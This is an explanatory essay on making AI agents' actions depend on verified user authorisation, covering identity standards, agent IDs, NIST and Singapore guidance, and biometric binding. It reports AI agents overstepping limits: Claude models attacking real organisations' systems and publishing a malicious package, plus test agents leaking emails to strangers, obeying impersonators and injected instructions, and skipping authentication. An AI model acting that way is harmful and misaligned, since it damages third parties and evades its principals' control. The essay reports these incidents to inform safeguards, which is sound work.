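# Accountability for AI Agents That Act for Users: Making an Agent's Actions Depend on Verified Authorisation

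## What does it mean for an AI agent to act for a user?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other computer systems, such as buying a ticket or sending a message, with little step-by-step direction from a person. It acts for a user when it does so on behalf of a particular person or organisation, who may then bear the consequences. Making agents accountable means being able to find out afterwards who the user was, what they had permitted, and who is responsible if the agent did something else. Researchers, companies and standards bodies have proposed ways to make an agent's actions depend on permission that others can check. Most of these proposals borrow ideas and much of their vocabulary from digital identity, an older field that deals with logins, passwords and access rights.

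### Agents and the parties around them

Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products, requiring each to have four traits rather than adding a new definition. The system must make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user. It must break a broad goal into steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls (requests to run some other program, such as a flight search) without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things in the world, and it must cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. A chatbot that only recommends flights doesn't qualify because it can't change anything, and a script that books the same train every Monday doesn't qualify because it can't handle a new task.

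Vague instructions make agents awkward for systems that check permission. In older software a person clicks "buy", and the click is a fairly clear record of what she meant to do. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, South (2025) points out that an agent may start from a forwarded email thread, or from a scanned invoice and a spoken command. With no click to record the person's intent, the agent's software has to work out from this material what she wants and how far its own authority reaches.

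Four parties matter when an agent acts for a user. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the provider is the company that supplies or runs the agent. The service is the website, application or other party the agent deals with. Third parties are people who never dealt with the agent but are affected by its actions. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe an agent that looks up a user's friends in her social media account to help draft an email. The friends are third parties, who have no contract with the provider and had no say in what the agent may read.

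The word "provider" can refer to several companies at once. Almost all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and most of the companies selling these products had not built the model. Some products let a business assemble its own agent from templates. The business cannot inspect the underlying model, and the company running the platform cannot foresee every way the agent will be used.

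### Identification, authentication, authorisation and accountability

A bank customer encounters identification, authentication, authorisation and accountability. When she opens her account, the bank compares her passport with her face to establish which person she is, which is identification. When she later logs in with a password and a code from her phone, the bank checks that she is the account holder she claims to be. This is authentication, which the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes as proving control of the things tied to an account. She then lets a budgeting app read her balance but not move her money. This permission is authorisation, and it determines which actions the app may take and on what. Later, a payment goes astray, and a regulator makes the bank explain what happened and repay her. Accountability means that an identifiable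 party can be made to do both.

Identification, authentication, authorisation and accountability usually occur together at a bank, but elsewhere some can be present without the others. A shopkeeper who recognises a thief on camera footage has identified him, and a court may hold him to account, although he never logged in to anything and had nobody's permission. A forum member who signs in as "bluefin72" has authenticated herself without revealing her name. If the moderators have suspended her right to post, she is authenticated but not authorised to post. If five colleagues share one login to a supplier's website, each may be authorised to place orders, but when an order for 400 chairs arrives, nobody can tell which of them placed it.

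In the case of the chairs, the supplier still gets paid, because the company owes the money no matter who placed the order. Accountability stops at the company. NIST lists two relevant senses of the word. In one, an action can be traced to a single entity. In the other, someone is answerable to a proper authority for what went wrong. The difference matters more for AI agents than for people, since a flawless trace may lead to software, which cannot repay anyone, so a person or company has to be answerable for what it does.

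Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) also separate these terms for agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST consultation paper. They ask what information should make up an agent's identity, what would count as strong authentication, and how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action. They cover tying an agent's actions back to a human authorisation under a separate heading.

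### Tokens, signatures and hashes

An access token is a piece of data, usually short-lived, that a program presents to a service to show what it is allowed to do. It resembles a hotel key card, which opens certain doors for a certain time, and the lock doesn't need the guest's name. The web guide *Authorization vs Authentication* also uses this comparison. The IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2020) gives the example of a printing service that uses a token to fetch a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without receiving her password.

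OAuth is a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, for giving one application limited access to a person's account with another. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a later IETF draft, describes the problems with giving the application the account password instead. The user cannot shut out one application without changing the password, which shuts out all of them, and a break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects. OAuth gives the application a token rather than the password, but tokens can also be stolen. Many are bearer tokens, which IDPro, an association of identity professionals, defines as tokens whose possession is enough to gain access, so a thief can use one as easily as the program it was meant for.

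A digital signature is a short piece of data that a signer computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the message has changed at all. The signature identifies the key that was used, but not necessarily the person who used it. It does not hide the message.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a text or file of any size. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a text that matches a given hash or find two texts with the same hash. A company that has kept only the hash of a conversation can therefore check later whether a transcript matches the original.

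### Delegation and impersonation

A user can let an agent act for her through delegation or impersonation, which may look alike to her. In delegation, the agent has limited authority and the service can tell it apart from the user. In impersonation, the agent uses the user's own login or token, so its actions look like hers to the service. Similarly, an assistant may sign a letter "on behalf of" the director, or sign the director's name with the director's permission, in which case the recipient doesn't know that an assistant was involved.

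*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. When A impersonates B, for all intents and purposes "A is B" within the rights that the token covers. Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity, and everyone concerned understands that A is representing B. The two differ in whether the service can detect that there are two parties, for instance because the token names both, rather than in how much power A has. An impersonation token can be limited to one resource, a few minutes or a single use, and its holder still passes for the user.

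Suppose an agent runs in its user's browser, where she is already logged in to an airline's website. The airline's log records her account number, the time, her home internet address, the name of her browser and the pages it requested. Every entry is accurate, but none shows that a machine acted. South calls the result a black hole for accountability, and considers it nearly impossible to distinguish the actions of an agent that works through the screen from its user's.

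Few products do much to help. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI was at work. Six agents gave websites browser names like Chrome's and connected from home or local internet addresses. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent digitally signed its requests so that a website could verify where they came from. These counts rest on public documents up to the end of 2025 and on the replies companies chose to give, so an agent may disclose more than its maker has documented. Even with a signature that identifies the product, the airline can't tell from it which customer sent the agent or what she allowed.

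"Nearly impossible" now looks too strong, though. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a decoy website and had seven browsing agents and 56 students carry out the same tasks on it, including booking a flight. The technical details of the browser helped little where several agents shared them. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement revealed the agents. Some pasted text where a person would type, and some made the pointer jump straight to a button without crossing the screen. A classifier trained on such features detected all seven agents, while the bot detection sold by Cloudflare, a large web infrastructure company, detected one.

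An ordinary log cannot show that a machine acted, but a website's operator can make a good guess by recording how each visitor types and moves the mouse. This requires monitoring human visitors just as closely. The guesses may also become less accurate, since Wang and colleagues expect that future agents could behave more like people. Even a correct guess does not show whether the account holder permitted this particular purchase.

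Dastidar (2026) argues in *Behind the Prompt* that a hidden instruction from an agent's operator could have produced any action the agent takes, so an observer cannot tell the agent's own choice from an order. Dastidar, who studied some 370,000 posts by 47,000 agents on a social platform built for agents, holds that better detectors will not solve this, because people configure their agents in private. This is a problem for services as much as for users. A customer who regrets a purchase can blame her agent, and the seller has no way to show that she ordered it. If she had recorded her request in a form she could not later alter, the seller could at least compare the purchase with it, though she might still have privately given her agent a different instruction.

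According to South and colleagues, a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions it needs for the specific action. When an agent impersonates its user, the service cannot begin these checks because it has no indication that an agent is involved.

### The $2,150 ticket

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF that carries no official endorsement. It gives no prices, so the dollar figures used here are invented, as are the exact terms of the request.

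A woman asks her agent to book a refundable economy flight for at most $400. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. Her card is then charged $2,150 for a non-refundable business-class seat.

She is the user, and the company that supplies her agent is its provider. The agency and the airline are services, but each also runs its own agent, so both are providers too. If her agent had entered her sister's phone number as an emergency contact, the sister would be a third party.

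Any of the three agents could have caused this. Her own agent may have dropped the price limit when it passed on the request. The agency's agent may have received the limit and ignored it. Or the airline's agent may have quoted an economy fare and then issued a different ticket. In each case, she would see the same charge on her card. The companies' separate logs may well not show which agent was at fault either. The airline's log could show a valid order from the agency, and the agency's log could show a valid order from her account, while the $400 limit appears only in the chat between her and her own agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that she cannot determine where the fault lies when she asks for a refund unless records link what she asked for to what each agent then did.

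This is one of the harder cases because it involves three companies. South says the existing standards for login and permission work well while an agent stays inside one organisation's systems, but may fall short once it crosses into another's. Booth and colleagues limit the first stage of NIST's project to agents within enterprises and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. A stranger's shopping agent is an external agent of this kind to an airline.

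Before anyone refunds her, somebody has to establish that she is the person whose account and card the agent used. They also have to establish whether she authorised only the $400 economy fare she typed or whatever her agent's settings allowed it to buy. Then they have to work out which of the three agents departed from that authorisation, who can prove it, and who pays the $2,150 if the agent at fault belongs to a company she has never dealt with.

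## Why should an agent's actions depend on verified authorisation?

These questions about the $2,150 ticket arise after the airline has taken the money. The airline could have settled some of them beforehand by requiring proof of which user the agent was acting for and what she had permitted. Suppose her grant, the part of her authority that she gave the agent for this task, covered one refundable economy seat for at most $400. A booking system that compared the order with the grant would have refused the sale and so prevented the dispute over a refund.

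The general proposal is that a service should carry out an agent's consequential actions only after checking that an identified user has authorised them. The argument for it draws on several papers and policy documents, and goes roughly like this:

1. AI agents take actions with serious consequences, some of which fall on people other than the user.
2. The people and services affected often can't tell whom an agent is acting for.
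3. If they can't find out, they can't make anyone explain the action or pay for the damage.
4. A check before the action would prevent some harms and make it possible to trace the rest to somebody.

Consequential actions should therefore depend on such a check, provided that it is worth its cost, which includes some of the user's privacy.

### How well the premises hold up

It is hard to dispute that agents take consequential actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives updating a customer database and making a payment as examples. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two authors of the agency's consultation paper, warns that an agent with broad access may delete whole datasets while pursuing its goal. But agents also do many harmless things, such as comparing prices on public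 web pages, so the fact that they take consequential actions only supports checking some of what they do.

Some services can tell whom an agent acts for more easily than others. A bank has already verified its customers and, as Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, can attribute whatever happens in an account to the account holder by default. Other services know their users only by a pseudonym. Identifying the user is hardest where there is no account at all, for instance when an agent telephones a stranger or negotiates with another company's agent. Users often make identification harder by giving agents their own passwords, a practice that NIST observes has quickly become common. NIST also observes that companies dealing with consumers have little control over how those consumers' agents identify themselves.

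The third premise rests on the fact that an agent is not a legal person and, being software, cannot repay anyone. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) quotes Jasmin Lau, a Singaporean minister, as saying, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." Kotz reports that two industry coalitions made a similar point to NIST, arguing that organisations have to be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility when an agent fails or exceeds its authority.

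As stated, though, the third premise is too strong. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) consider a fraudster whose agents make scam phone calls, and concede that the police could already trace the agents' internet addresses through internet service providers. An ID might only save the police time. A victim might also be able to pursue the agent's provider without learning who the user was. A weaker claim still holds, that an anonymous agent can be difficult to trace. Tracing it may take a warrant and several companies' cooperation, which the police may think worthwhile for a large fraud but probably not for one airline ticket.

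Most of the disagreement concerns the last premise, and there is little direct evidence for it. *IDs for AI Systems* relies on hypothetical cases and on analogies with aircraft tail numbers and the certificates that websites use to prove their domain names. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds licence plates and the checks that ride-hailing companies make on drivers. These analogies are reasonable, but an agent's ID could be copied much faster and more widely than a licence plate. The 2024 paper recommends only limited experimentation with IDs, which seems about right given such limited evidence.

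Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone wants to identify agents. The paper's premises suggest at least two reasons, which require different information. A forum that wants to stop a malfunctioning agent from posting only needs to recognise that agent, while a traveller who wants her money back needs a person or company to claim it from and some evidence of what she had allowed the agent to do.

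### From agent IDs to traceable identity

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system its own ID. An instance is roughly one user's chat session with the system. Two people using the same model run separate instances, which may behave quite differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one. Each ID would contain a unique identifier and further information, or links to it, such as a document describing the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

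In the scam-call example, the fraudster starts one agent, which creates several sub-agents, possibly with different companies, and each sub-agent calls victims. The phone company stores the sub-agent's ID with the record of each call. From a single complaint, the police can then follow the links between instances back to the original agent and, with the provider's help, to its user.

For this to work, the telephone company must be able to trust the ID. Someone might alter it in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing technology can deal with all three problems, with encryption to protect the ID in transit, a digital signature to show who issued it, and other standards to bind it to particular outputs. These measures don't ensure that the information in the ID is correct. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released new versions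 of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

Providers would do most of the work, creating the IDs and sending them with each request. Services would collect the IDs and could slow down agents that had none, though Chan and colleagues would still let these agents in. Developers would have to keep the description of the system up to date. Including the user's name was optional, and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes were high. The proposed ID also did not state what the user had permitted, so the airline would have known which agent was ordering the ticket but not that there was a $400 limit.

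*Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the user a larger role through identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when a court asks, much as internet service providers do now. Chan and colleagues want services to be able to make this link, but they don't propose requiring it everywhere, partly because losing anonymity could deter whistleblowers.

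The paper predicts that digital platforms will adopt identity binding first, because they have their own reasons to want it. One man defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts, which would have been harder if each account had needed a real person behind it. Services could also create agent channels, which are separate entrances for agents, and require IDs there without inconveniencing human visitors. For users and their employers, the paper proposes oversight layers, which let a person step in before an agent acts and can record their approval. A company can benefit from an oversight layer even if no other company adopts one, unlike an ID, which other parties must recognise for it to be useful.

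In May 2026, researchers, officials and AI companies met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety. The guidance on agents that followed in July contains ten principles. One is traceable identity, which means it should be possible to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation. The mention of authorisation is a change from 2024. An agent would carry credentials that cover a limited set of actions for a limited time and that it cannot pass to another agent.

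The guidance also divides the work in more detail. Companies that develop models would document where a model came from and announce changes large enough to require a new check. Those that build agents would issue the credentials and make sure each agent carries proof of who authorised it. Deployers, the organisations that use agents, would decide when credentials expire and renew them. Cloud platforms would tie each credential to the environment in which the agent runs, so that a thief could not use it elsewhere. The guidance has no corresponding list of duties for the shops, banks and websites that receive the agents, although a credential does little good if nobody checks it.

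### Where NIST and Singapore stand

NIST similarly says that an agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. For agents inside companies, it thinks OAuth and other existing protocols already provide much of this. Doing this for consumers' agents is harder. Standards bodies have only begun to work out how to give an agent credentials bound to its user, and NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

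The February 2026 consultation paper was a draft for comment, so none of this is a rule. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST plans to follow it with further posts, an online resource hub and publications that help organisations apply identity standards to agents.

Singapore's framework is also guidance, for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA tells them to manage agents' identities and access so that they can trace and control what the agents do, and to require human approval at significant points such as irreversible actions. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's summary, adds that each agent should have a human user or a department that authorises its actions. Naming only a department provides rather weak accountability,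 because if five people in it can give the agent orders, an outsider still can't tell who wanted the 400 chairs.

The government has since considered going further. In October 2026 it told Parliament that existing guidelines apply to agents and that it was reviewing its safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). In November the member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where anyone dealing with an agent could verify its identity and permissions. Lau supported the aim but left open whether Singapore needs a registry. Lau said trust in agents depends on knowing who the agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it.

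According to AsiaOne, the Monetary Authority of Singapore is developing a system with banks and AI companies that would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and keep records for auditors. This is the part of the two countries' plans that comes closest to making an action depend on verified authorisation. Singapore's government technology agency is also building an internal registry of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them.

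### Who could require the check, and for what

A provider could build the check into the agent's software, so that the agent cannot send a payment order without a matching grant. The provider is well placed to do this because it has the conversation in which the user set the $400 limit. But it can impose the check only on its own customers, and someone who runs an open model on her own computer may have no provider.

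The service controls whatever the agent is trying to obtain, so it can impose the check on agents from any provider. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that services enforce restrictions themselves rather than rely only on the software that connects agents to them, since anyone can write a connector that ignores IDs. It also suggests that, in exchange for presenting an ID, an agent could skip the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. But an airline gains little from strict checks if its customers can take their agents to a less strict competitor.

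A payment network avoids this problem because competing shops use the same network, so it could require the check from all of them. But it could do so only for payments, not for actions such as sending a defamatory message or deleting a database. The law could in principle cover all these actions, and governments already require identity checks for some financial transactions. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could make financial institutions request IDs when AI systems move large sums.

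They do not think that every service should require IDs, because IDs carry burdens and risks of their own. They single out large financial transactions and contact with human beings as the places to start. Combined with IMDA's advice on irreversible actions, this suggests a scale on which the check becomes stricter as the possible damage grows. One version might look like this:

| What the agent does | What the service checks |
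|---|---|
| Reads a public web page | Nothing |
| Reads the user's private messages | That the user gave this agent access to them |
| Telephones or writes to a stranger | That an identifiable person stands behind the agent, whose name can stay sealed unless someone complains |
| Makes a small purchase | That the user's grant covers the item and the price |
| Moves a large sum or deletes data for good | The user's verified identity, the grant, and her approval of this particular action |

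Such a scale has at least two problems. An agent could stay below a $500 threshold by making fifty purchases of $10, so the service would have to count totals as well as single payments. If the agent spreads the purchases over fifty shops, only the bank or the payment network can add them up. Price is also a poor guide to damage. Publishing software costs nothing, and thousands of people may install it.

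### Four objections

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the identity systems now being built will let a website identify its visitors but won't settle whether to admit them. Several commenters on NIST's post had a related worry. One wrote that permissions limit what an agent can access, but not what it does with that access. Another pointed out that a user authorises a task at one moment, but the agent may later change tools or hand part of the work to another agent. Even if each step is valid, the overall result may be something the user never wanted.

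This seems right as a criticism of identification alone. An airline can know that an agent belongs to a certain woman in Leeds without knowing whether she wanted a business-class seat. Authorisation does somewhat better, because the airline can check the order against a $400 limit without knowing what anyone intended. Businesses mostly treat people this way too. A bank doesn't ask why a customer is withdrawing cash, partly because it can find her later if something is wrong.

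But the reply doesn't cover every case. If the agent books a $390 flight to the wrong city, the order is within the price limit, so the check passes. It also passes if an attacker has taken over the agent and stays within its permissions. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on government security guidance, describes compromised agents that approve payments or alter contracts while the logs look legitimate. A narrower grant could specify the city as well as the price, so the check would catch more of these cases. But the user would then have to spell out in advance much of what she wanted the agent to work out.

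The user may also be malicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use its Claude models for scams, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and surveillance, among other things. A fraudster who authorises each scam call passes any check on whether the user authorised it. For such misuse, the case for verified authorisation has to rest on what happens afterwards, when the police have a name and a platform can recognise a banned user who returns.

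Requiring IDs deters people who would use their own names, but a determined fraudster won't. Chan and colleagues compare the problem to adults who buy alcohol for minors. People can lend their IDs or hand over what they obtained with them, and thieves can steal IDs. Theft is the most troubling possibility, because the trail then leads to an innocent person who may not have the expertise to show that the system was wrong. Chan and colleagues sensibly conclude that investigators should not treat an ID as the only evidence, so investigations that use IDs will be slower and harder than the scam-call example suggests.

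Another problem is that only some people will comply. Criminals can choose a provider that doesn't issue IDs, or run their own agents. Supporters reply that anyone who wants to use a service has to meet its terms. A telephone company can refuse lines to agents without an ID, whether or not fraudsters cooperate. The 2024 paper also cites HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, which became the norm without central enforcement once browsers warned users away from sites that lacked it.

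I think the comparison breaks down where agents impersonate people.

A browser can detect whether a website uses HTTPS, but an airline often cannot tell that a visitor to its website is an agent. If the airline demands proof of authorisation only from agents that identify themselves, it gives them a reason to stop identifying themselves. If it demands proof from everyone, it burdens its human customers too. In 2025, Chan and colleagues hoped that agents would prefer separate channels because they struggled with websites made for people, but warned that this incentive might not last. It has since weakened, and the agents that Wang and colleagues tested could book a flight on an ordinary website. The objection is therefore strongest on the open web and much weaker where a service already verifies every customer, as banks do.

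The last objection is that another approach, such as making the provider pay for the harm, might work better. A provider is easier to find than a user, usually has more money, and can repair a faulty agent. But the victim would still need some way to identify which provider's agent was involved. The provider would also want a record of what the user authorised, so that it could tell whether the agent malfunctioned or the user told it to commit fraud. Liability and verified authorisation therefore seem to complement each other, at least for agents that have a provider.

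Another candidate is certification, in which an independent body tests agents and vouches for them. In Singapore, IMDA has introduced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Online certification has a mixed record. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes how TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often failed to carry out the checks it claimed to make. One researcher found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Even when the checks are done properly, a certificate only describes how an agent tends to behave and can't show whether the person who sent the agent today had any right to use the card.

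### When the victims had authorised nothing

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. The models were doing security exercises in which each had to find a secret on a fictional target's machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. No instruction specified which systems they were allowed to attack.

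The user in these cases was in effect Anthropic, which was running exercises built by an outside partner. Anthropic had authorised an attack, but only on a fictional target. If the only check had been whether an identified user had authorised the agent to break into a system, the agent might well have passed. But the organisations the models attacked had not authorised this, and Anthropic had no authority over their systems to pass on. A useful check therefore has to cover the system owner's permission as well as the user's. This second permission is easy to overlook when an agent buys something ordinary, such as a plane ticket, because the airline already wants to sell it.

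Requiring the owner's permission would not have stopped an agent that got in another way. In one incident, the model found a password in a file and used it to gain control of a system. NIST recommends credentials that work only for the program that received them. These can make many stolen credentials useless, whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent.

One incident offers some support for checking who stands behind an agent. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model needed an email address to open an account, and it first tried to get one by paying for a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email service that didn't require a phone number and that the repository had not blocked. If the repository had required proof of an identifiable person, the model would have needed to steal or fake that proof.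 The phone number requirement was a weaker check of this kind, and it did delay the model. Requiring proof of identity would also shut out programmers who prefer to publish under a pseudonym.

Anthropic tested this more directly with another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional one. In its written reasoning, the model treated the company as real but raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of reruns of key moments. Researchers then restarted the model from points in the original run and changed what it saw. Without changes, it acted against the company's system in about 69% of reruns. A record showing that the company was a real, long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read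 from the system without changing anything. An explicit prohibition in the model's instructions reduced the figure to zero.

These results suggest that clear information about permission can matter a good deal, even where information about possible harm does not. But they come from one model in one situation, and a notice works only if the model heeds it. A check in the service's own software doesn't depend on the model's compliance. Other safeguards would have done more to stop these incidents. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them, and found that the filters on one of its released models, which screen for signs of a cyberattack, would have blocked the three it studied in depth. Its testing before release had not shown misalignment this severe, which is a reason not to rely on certification alone.

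Tracing the attacks afterwards was slow. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four, which took place in January 2026. The company found it only after coming across further transcripts in August, and then notified the victim. An ID attached to the model's internet traffic could have shown the victim whom to contact in January. But probably no one would have attached one, because the exercise was not supposed to produce any internet traffic.

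## How is the user identified, and how much must others know?

An ID on an agent's traffic is useful only if it leads to the right person. For the woman who wanted a $400 ticket, that takes two checks. Her agent must verify that the instruction came from her, and the airline must verify that a real person is behind the agent and is entitled to spend the money. Either check can pass while the other fails. If her flatmate picks up her unlocked phone and orders a flight, the airline gets a valid request from a real customer's agent, but the instruction came from the wrong person. If a thief enters her card number into his own agent, the agent is following its proper user, but he has no right to use the card.

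### Agents that obey strangers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, access to the chat platform Discord and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Each agent had an "owner", the study's word for the user, but the agents also carried out most requests from other people unless something looked obviously harmful. A researcher who was not the owner told one agent that time was running out and received a list of 124 emails with their senders and subject lines, then the full text of nine emails unrelated to the request. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

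One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent detected that the account's permanent ID number was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and settings files and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

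These examples don't establish how often agents fail, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and one successful attempt was enough to show one. The agents also refused some requests, such as one to help fake an email's sender. But some refusals were based on unreliable checks. Two agents correctly dismissed a fraudulent message about a hijacked Discord account, but they checked by asking that same account whether anyone had hijacked it.

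Later tests suggest that better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models that each served several simulated people with different authority. In one test, the model guarded confidential records, such as salaries, while people without access tried to persuade it to reveal them. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 out of 100 for protecting the records in the first round, but 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for protecting the records, but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1 and 92.9.

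Yang and colleagues take the leaks as a reason to check authority outside the model. Another reason is that if a model decides whether to run the check, somebody may be able to persuade it not to. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an experiment in which Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues gave agents credentials to authenticate each other, and the agents occasionally agreed to skip authentication.

### Matching the owner's face

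Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, propose tying an agent to its user's body. Their system works roughly as follows:

1. The user enrols. Her device scans her face, fingerprint or iris, reduces the scan to a list of numbers called a template, and stores the template in the agent's configuration.
2. Before a sensitive operation, the device takes a new scan and compares it with the template. If they don't match, the agent refuses to continue.
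3. To authorise a task, the agent's software drafts a verifiable credential, a signed digital statement that others can check without asking its issuer each time. It names the user, the agent, the task, what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The user passes the scan again, and the software signs the credential with her secret key.
5. The agent sends the service this credential and a proof that the scan matched.

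For faces, the template is a list of 128 numbers. The software compares a new scan *a* with the template *b* by computing (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). The result is 1 when the two lists are proportional and smaller the more they differ. The scan passes if the result reaches a set threshold. Raising the threshold makes the software less likely to accept someone who looks like the user, such as her sister, but more likely to reject the user herself, who may have new glasses.

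The proof in the last step is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the underlying data. The airline can therefore check that somebody's face matched without receiving a picture or a template. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, the proof took 15 seconds to produce and 14 milliseconds to check. The full system also proves that the agent's configuration and each step of its work were as registered. For a three-step task, the published times total about 160 seconds, which is too slow for everyday purchases such as lunch, though acceptable for a major one such as a house.

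The owner check would have stopped the flatmate, and probably the impostor on Discord, but it has at least two gaps. The formula measures how similar two lists of numbers are but doesn't check that the new one came from a live face, so a thief who copied the template might simply submit it as the new scan. Verifying the owner also doesn't prevent prompt injection, in which an agent reads text planted in other material and treats it as an instruction. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a "constitution" stored in a document that the researcher could still edit, and later added orders to it. The agent then tried to shut down other agents.

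A simpler remedy would cover many ordinary cases. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent its owner's permanent account ID, so that copying the owner's name is no longer enough to impersonate them in any channel. If software outside the model compared the IDs before passing on a message, an impostor couldn't manipulate the model into ignoring a mismatch. This works only on platforms that have such IDs, and it can't distinguish the user from a flatmate using her phone.

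### What the service learns

Even if the agent has identified its user correctly, the airline still knows nothing about her. It could ask for several kinds of evidence, listed here from least to most revealing.

| What the user shows | What the service learns | Who can trace her later |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of being a person | That some real person stands behind the agent | With a good design, nobody |
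| Proof of one attribute | That this person is, for instance, over 18 | With a good design, nobody |
| A pseudonym | What the same customer has done here before | Whoever holds the link to her name, if anyone does |
| An ordinary customer account | Usually an email address, and often a card and a home address | The service, and anyone who can obtain its records |
| Her legal identity, from a government-backed wallet | Her name and whatever else she agrees to show | The service, directly |

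A personhood credential is a verifiable credential which shows that its holder is a real person, but not which one. Issuers usually aim to give each person only one, so that nobody can pose as many customers. The credential fits agents rather awkwardly, because a service that receives it from an agent learns only that a person obtained it at some point, not that she is paying attention now. *Toward Web 4.0* adds that the rule of one account per person doesn't carry over to agents, since they are distinguished by model, operator and capabilities rather than by a body. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for what happens to agents when their owners die, requires every agent to have a human owner, but concedes that this requirement is only as reliable as the personhood check's ability to exclude increasingly capable agents.

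The digital identity wallet, at the other end of the table, is an app that holds official credentials. The European Union's version will hold identity cards, driving licences, education records and disability certificates, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Member states have until 24 December 2026 to introduce it, but a Latvian official said that practically none would manage it. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) had earlier reported that 24 of the 27 would be late. McConvey's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, sees the wallet as a foundation for trust in AI agents.

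How far others can rely on a credential depends on how carefully the issuer checked the person's identity, which is graded by identity assurance levels. NIST's guidelines have three levels, ranging from light checks of a person's details to a meeting with trained staff who also record a fingerprint or facial image. EU law distinguishes low, substantial and high, and requires the EU's digital identity wallet to meet the high level. But even the highest level only describes what the issuer did at enrolment, and someone else may now have the enrolled person's phone and PIN.

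Knowing who a user is also doesn't show what she is entitled to do, and she can pass on only authority that she has herself. A passport from the employee who ordered the 400 chairs wouldn't have shown that his company let him buy furniture. Evidence of authority has to come from whoever controls the thing in question, such as the company for its purchasing budget, the bank for a card, or perhaps a court for the affairs of someone who can't manage them. This evidence can often replace identification. If the company signs a statement that the holder of a certain key may spend up to $5,000 on furniture, the supplier doesn't need the employee's name.

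### Showing an airline only what it needs

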